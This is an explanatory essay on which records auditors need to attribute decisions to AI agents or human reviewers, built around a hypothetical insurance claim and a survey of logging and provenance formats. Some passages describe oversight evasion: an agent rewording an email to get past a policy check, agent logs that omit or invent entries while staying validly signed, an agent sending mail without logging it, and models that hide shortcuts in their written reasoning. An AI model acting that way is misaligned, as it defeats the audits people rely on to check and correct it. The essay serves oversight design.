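Article 27 of the AI Act comes closest to Green's first stage. Before using certain high-risk systems, public bodies and some private companies, including life and health insurers, will have to assess the effects on people's rights and describe their human oversight. They won't have to show that the oversight works or obtain the public's approval.

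## What must a record contain for an auditor to attribute decisions?

An organisation can use only recorded evidence to show that its reviewers took a real part in its decisions. In software development, the record is often a commit, a saved set of code changes that carries an author's name. At the insurer, the record is the clerk's verdict and the time. Both records show that a person accepted a result, but not what the person saw, what else they could have chosen, or whether they read anything.

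A long log can still lack a fact that an auditor needs. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that looks up customer records and then sends an email. The log shows both actions but omits that a policy check blocked an earlier email, and that the agent changed the text and got a person's approval on the second attempt. Without those steps, an auditor can't tell whether the person approved a routine email or one that the agent had reworded to get round the policy. If checking a rule requires a field that is missing from every relevant entry, an auditor can't tell whether the agent followed the rule, however many other entries the log contains.

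### One claim, fully recorded

The table lists the fields an auditor needs to attribute a decision, filled in for a hypothetical insurance claim for water damage to a kitchen. In this example, the insurer hid the agent's recommendation until the clerk had recorded a first judgement, as it might for a random 5% of claims.

| Field | Question it answers | Entry for claim 417 |
|---|---|---|
| Options considered | What else could have happened? | Deny, pay, or ask for a plumber's report |
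| Who proposed each | Whose idea was it? | Agent: deny. Clerk: pay, ask for a report |
| What the reviewer's screen displayed | What could the reviewer have known? | Claim form and five photographs from 10:02; recommendation and the agent's $9,500 valuation from 10:06 |
| First judgement | Did the advice change the reviewer's mind? | "Pay", at 10:06, before the recommendation appeared |
| Reviewer and authority | Could this person change the result? | Clerk 12, who may reverse any recommendation under $20,000 |
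| Times | Was there time to check before the decision took effect? | Opened 3 March, 10:02; report requested 10:11; verdict 5 March, 14:30; payment 6 March |
| Changes made | What did the review alter? | Denial became payment; valuation unchanged |
| Standing instructions | What had people settled beforehand? | Policy version 3, by the manager: no payment for slow leaks |
| Link to outcome | Which sessions led to this result? | Agent sessions A and B; payment 8841 |

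An ordinary approval log would show only that the clerk reversed a denial at 14:30 on 5 March. With the full record, an auditor can find three decisions. The manager decided that the insurer does not pay for slow leaks. The clerk decided that this leak was not slow, after asking for evidence that the agent had not requested. The agent valued the damage at $9,500. The clerk accepted that figure, so whether the agent or the clerk gets credit for it depends on the attribution rule.

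The first judgement shows that the clerk thought of paying before he saw any advice. The display field is more useful for showing what he didn't consider than what he did. If he never opened the photographs, he can't have weighed them, but four minutes on his screen doesn't prove that he looked at them.

Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, reaches a partly similar list by asking what a reader needs to explain a decision, know its limits, repeat it and challenge it. The ten questions include some that the table leaves out, such as what the decision does not establish and where someone can contest it. A claimant would need to know the latter. But none of them covers the options the decider rejected or a first judgement, because the list is meant for explaining a decision, not for dividing the credit.

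Filling in every field doesn't guarantee a useful record. A clerk who has to give a reason for every verdict could paste in "consistent with policy" 1,000 times. When software checked only the structure of a record in Brandes's own format, it accepted the record even though the claim, the rule and the route of challenge were all blank. Brandes also examined 25 statements that online platforms had filed in an EU database to explain why they had restricted content. Eighteen had no free text explaining why the content fell under the rule. A language model graded the statements and Brandes checked the grades, so another reader might count differently.

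A record must also show when it was written. A reader can't distinguish an accurate explanation written a month later from an excuse, so Brandes flags any record made more than 24 hours after the decision. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) points out that an objection logged only after the decision shows that the organisation heard it, but not that it could have changed the decision.

### Agentic Process Evidence, step by step

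Agentic Process Evidence, which Kainan and Hershman proposed in October 2026, is meant to connect an outcome to the agent sessions behind it. It works in five steps:

1. Software attached to the agent's harness, the program that runs the agent and carries out its tool calls, saves a log of each session. The log contains the prompts, the model's written reasoning, the tool calls and the replies.
2. When the work produces an outcome, such as a commit, the software computes a digest of each log. A digest is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and it changes if anyone alters the file.
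3. The software writes a statement about the outcome and signs it with a key that the agent cannot reach. The statement cites the logs and their digests. It can also list the tools and the policies the agent received. It must name an owner, who is accountable for the work, and it can name human reviewers.
4. A registry stores the logs and the statement.
5. Before the company merges or releases the code, another program checks the signature and the digests and compares the statement with company policy. It blocks the release if the statement is missing, and a company can also have it block any statement that names no reviewer. A language model can check the logs against policies written in ordinary prose.

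An auditor can start from a commit and find every captured session that contributed to it. If a tool later turns out to be compromised, the company can also find the work that involved that tool.

The statement contains much less about what people did. In one of the paper's invented examples, three sessions over about 20 minutes lead to one commit, and a developer called Ada is both the owner and the only reviewer. The reviewer field contains her email address and nothing about what she read or changed. In another, an agent produces the same commit with nobody watching. Ada is still the owner, and the main sign that no person was involved is the missing reviewer field. If a policy required a reviewer, adding Ada's address would satisfy it, whether or not she had looked at the code.

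The example closest to the insurer's case is a support agent that denies a customer's refund in 17 seconds. No person reviews the case, and the listed owner is a team's email address. The company may leave out the session log if it contains another firm's product secrets. An auditor would then have the result and a short summary but could not check the reasoning.

Of the items in the table for claim 417, the statement covers the reviewer's identity, the start and end times, the standing instructions and the link to the outcome. The session logs may show who proposed what. The format has no standard field for what the reviewer saw or for a first judgement, but an insurer could add both as custom fields.

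Kainan and Hershman work for JFrog, which sells the kind of registry the scheme requires. They describe the design and report no results from using it, so there is no evidence yet of how often sessions go missing or how many bad releases the checks would stop.

### Other formats

PROV, a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium, describes how data came about using three basic categories: entities (data), activities (processes) and agents (the people or software responsible). *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) adds categories for AI agents, prompts, model calls and tools. The paper applies these to metal 3D printing, where an AI agent chooses how to print each layer and one bad choice can affect all later choices. Someone who finds a flaw can trace it back through the agent's choices to the prompts and sensor data.

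In a PROV record of claim 417, the photographs would be entities, the valuation would be an activity, and the clerk and the AI would both be agents. But according to *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of this work, PROV does not directly express that evidence supports or contradicts a statement. So the record could show that the AI used a photograph in recommending a denial, without showing that the photograph contradicted the recommendation.

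Legal scholars start from what a court or regulator would need. *Decision Provenance* (2018) proposes tracing the data flows that lead to a decision and the effects that follow. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) also includes the people and organisations around the system. Its framework draws on English administrative law, under which courts mostly examine how an official reached a decision, not whether it was right. The framework covers commissioning a system, building its model, using it and investigating it afterwards.

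An auditor following this framework would look for the manager's reasons for excluding slow leaks, which the agent's session log would probably not contain. However, Cobbe and colleagues leave each organisation to decide what to record at each stage. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, 2026) offers software for a similar purpose. It keeps technical events, approvals and waivers, which show that someone allowed an exception, in one chronological record.

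*Agent Trace* (2026), an early draft of a code-labelling format from Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, labels parts of a program as human, AI, mixed or unknown in origin. Like the line counts in SWE-chat, these labels show who wrote the code but not who decided what it should do.

OpenTelemetry, an open standard for monitoring software, is useful mainly to engineers. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, which are still in development, define standard entries for events such as starting an agent or running a tool. They also define a field for the system message, which holds the standing instructions a model receives separately from the conversation. But as TinyFish's *the otel genai spec has an implicit reader* points out, the fields that identify an agent show which software ran, not who authorised it.

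*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports that two official standards for AI logs were close to completion in September 2026. The international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, was at the final-draft stage, and the European one, prEN 18229-1, was awaiting approval. The paper also examines a draft on agents' identities from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. The draft requires a record to include the action an agent requested, but doesn't require details such as the recipient of an email. An auditor might therefore learn that a person had authorised the agent to send email, but not whether the authorisation covered a particular recipient. In a security checklist, the organisation OWASP asks for more, including the approver's identity, the time, the details of the action and the outcome.

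### What a signature proves

A valid signature on a log shows that whoever holds the key signed this exact text and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the text is true or complete. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this with a coding agent whose harness sealed its own log with a chain of digests. They made the harness leave out one of the model's replies in 14 runs and invent a sentence in another 14, and the seal was valid in all 28.

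Logs can be incomplete even if nobody has tampered with them. When the model behind SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, requested several tool calls at once, the harness refused the request and recorded neither the request nor the refusal. Because of this and a similar fault, tool calls were missing from the logs of 19 of 28 runs with one model. Dai and colleagues examined 365 unaltered logs from five harnesses and found 33 that would mislead a reader and contained no sign of the problem for an auditor to notice. Nearly all of the 33 came from SWE-agent.

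Careful reading of a log often fails to reveal that it has been altered. When Dai and colleagues made one careful change to each of 115 logs, the best-performing language model flagged 49% of the altered logs and 5% of the originals. Human readers, deciding by majority, flagged 37% and 10%. Comparing each log with a second one, kept by separate software that recorded what passed between the harness and the model, worked much better. In a test on new runs, this method caught 64 of 66 alterations and flagged none of the 84 clean logs. None of the 16 agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework itself.

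Zhao shows how a second record can settle a claim about human approval. In an invented example, a firm claims that "a person approves every external email" its agent sends. Zhao first narrows this to something an auditor can check. For every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March, a person must have approved the recipient and the attachment beforehand on a separate authorisation server. The agent, that server and the firm's mail gateway each keep a log. The auditor finds four kinds of case:

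- For one email, all three logs agree. A person approved it at 10:02:11 and the gateway delivered it four seconds later.
- For another, the agent's log contains a confirmation from its chat window, but the server has no matching approval. If the server's log is complete, this one email disproves the firm's claim.
- For a third, the firm has lost the server's log for that hour, so the auditor cannot tell whether anyone approved it.
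- The agent's signed log lists three emails, but the gateway delivered four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth without logging it, or a person may have used the account.

To confirm that a person approved every email an agent sent, an auditor needs a complete log of those emails, kept by a system that neither the agent nor its operators control. The agent's own log can disprove the claim if it shows one unapproved email, but it can't prove the claim, because it would look the same if the agent had sent another email without approval and not recorded it.

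If the insurer's existing payment and letter systems keep their own logs, an auditor can match every payment and denial to a clerk's verdict. A separate document viewer could record which files the clerk opened. But even the best of these records would show only that someone using the clerk's account approved the claim, not what that person understood.

### Decisions that leave little trace

People make some decisions away from the software. Suppose the clerk phones his supervisor about claim 417, and she tells him to ask for a plumber's report. The record attributes the idea to the clerk, and an auditor could correct this only by asking them. This error doesn't change the human share, because the clerk and the supervisor are both people. But if the clerk got the idea from a chatbot on his own phone, the record attributes an AI's proposal to a person, which overstates the human share.

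Links between sessions can also be missing. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that delegates a task to a second agent, which uses an outside tool to fetch sensitive data. If the log shows only the second agent's request, an auditor cannot tell who started the task. In Kainan and Hershman's format, the field that links a session to the one that started it is optional. Programmers can also rewrite their local history before sharing their code, so a session may refer to a commit that no longer exists. Kainan and Hershman therefore recommend attaching the evidence to the version that reaches the company's main copy of the code.

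An agent's written reasoning is weak evidence of why it acted. Developers who penalise a model for what it writes in its reasoning can teach it to stop mentioning shortcuts while it goes on taking them. If an agent writes that it recommended denying a claim because the leak was slow, its recommendation may still have depended on something else. An auditor could test the stated reason better by rerunning the claim with a different date for the leak.

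Written reasoning is still useful for finding things to check. Kirgis and colleagues note that an agent's intentions often appear there before it acts on them. But readers may mistake it for confirmation. When Dai and colleagues asked three language models to label the evidence for their answers, the models overstated by 18 to 55 percentage points the share that rested on more than the agent's own words. An attribution classifier could make the same mistake.

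### What detailed records cost

Text records take little storage or computing time. At roughly four bytes per token, the 130 billion tokens that OpenAI's agents produced on the Navier–Stokes problem would take about half a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary disk. Nian and colleagues found that checking each action before it ran and keeping a tamper-evident record added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds.

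The burden on staff is greater. A record of when the clerk opened each photograph helps an auditor, but it also tracks his working day minute by minute. Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025), in *Accountability Capture*, surveyed 100 people who build, manage or use algorithmic systems. Fifty-eight said record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of those called the changes positive, for example because staff documented their work more carefully. But 23 said employees had tried to resist or evade record-keeping. One described people changing large amounts of data to meet their performance targets, then changing it back after the audit. The respondents came from an online recruitment platform, so these numbers may not be typical.

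Staff can also satisfy a measure without doing what it is meant to measure. Chappidi and colleagues describe employees who met an office attendance rule by swiping in briefly and leaving, after which Amazon began requiring visits of at least two hours. If the insurer judged its clerks by how long they kept files open, they could leave files open during lunch. If it counted first judgements, they could type "pay" every time, and if it wanted a higher override rate, they could reverse the decisions on a few small claims each week. The insurer could reduce this temptation by keeping audit records out of performance reviews and by relying more on planted errors, which are harder to catch without careful review.

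Full records also put claimants' privacy at risk, because they copy medical, financial and family details into another system. Deleting the logs after a time would reduce this risk. Under Kainan and Hershman's scheme, the signed statement would survive, but an auditor could no longer read the sessions. The digest would only let the auditor check whether a copy of the log, if someone produced one, matched the original.

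Cobbe and colleagues warn against recording everything, partly because too much information can hide what matters. They argue that records should be relevant, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible to the people who will use them. The insurer could keep full records for its largest claims and a random sample of the rest, and only the basic log for the others. If the clerk had opened the photographs in 15 of 50 randomly sampled claims, the insurer could estimate that he opens them about 30% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from about 19% to 44%. The estimate is fair only if the clerk doesn't know which claims are in the sample. Because he can see when the software is hiding the recommendation, the insurer would need a separate sample for first judgements.
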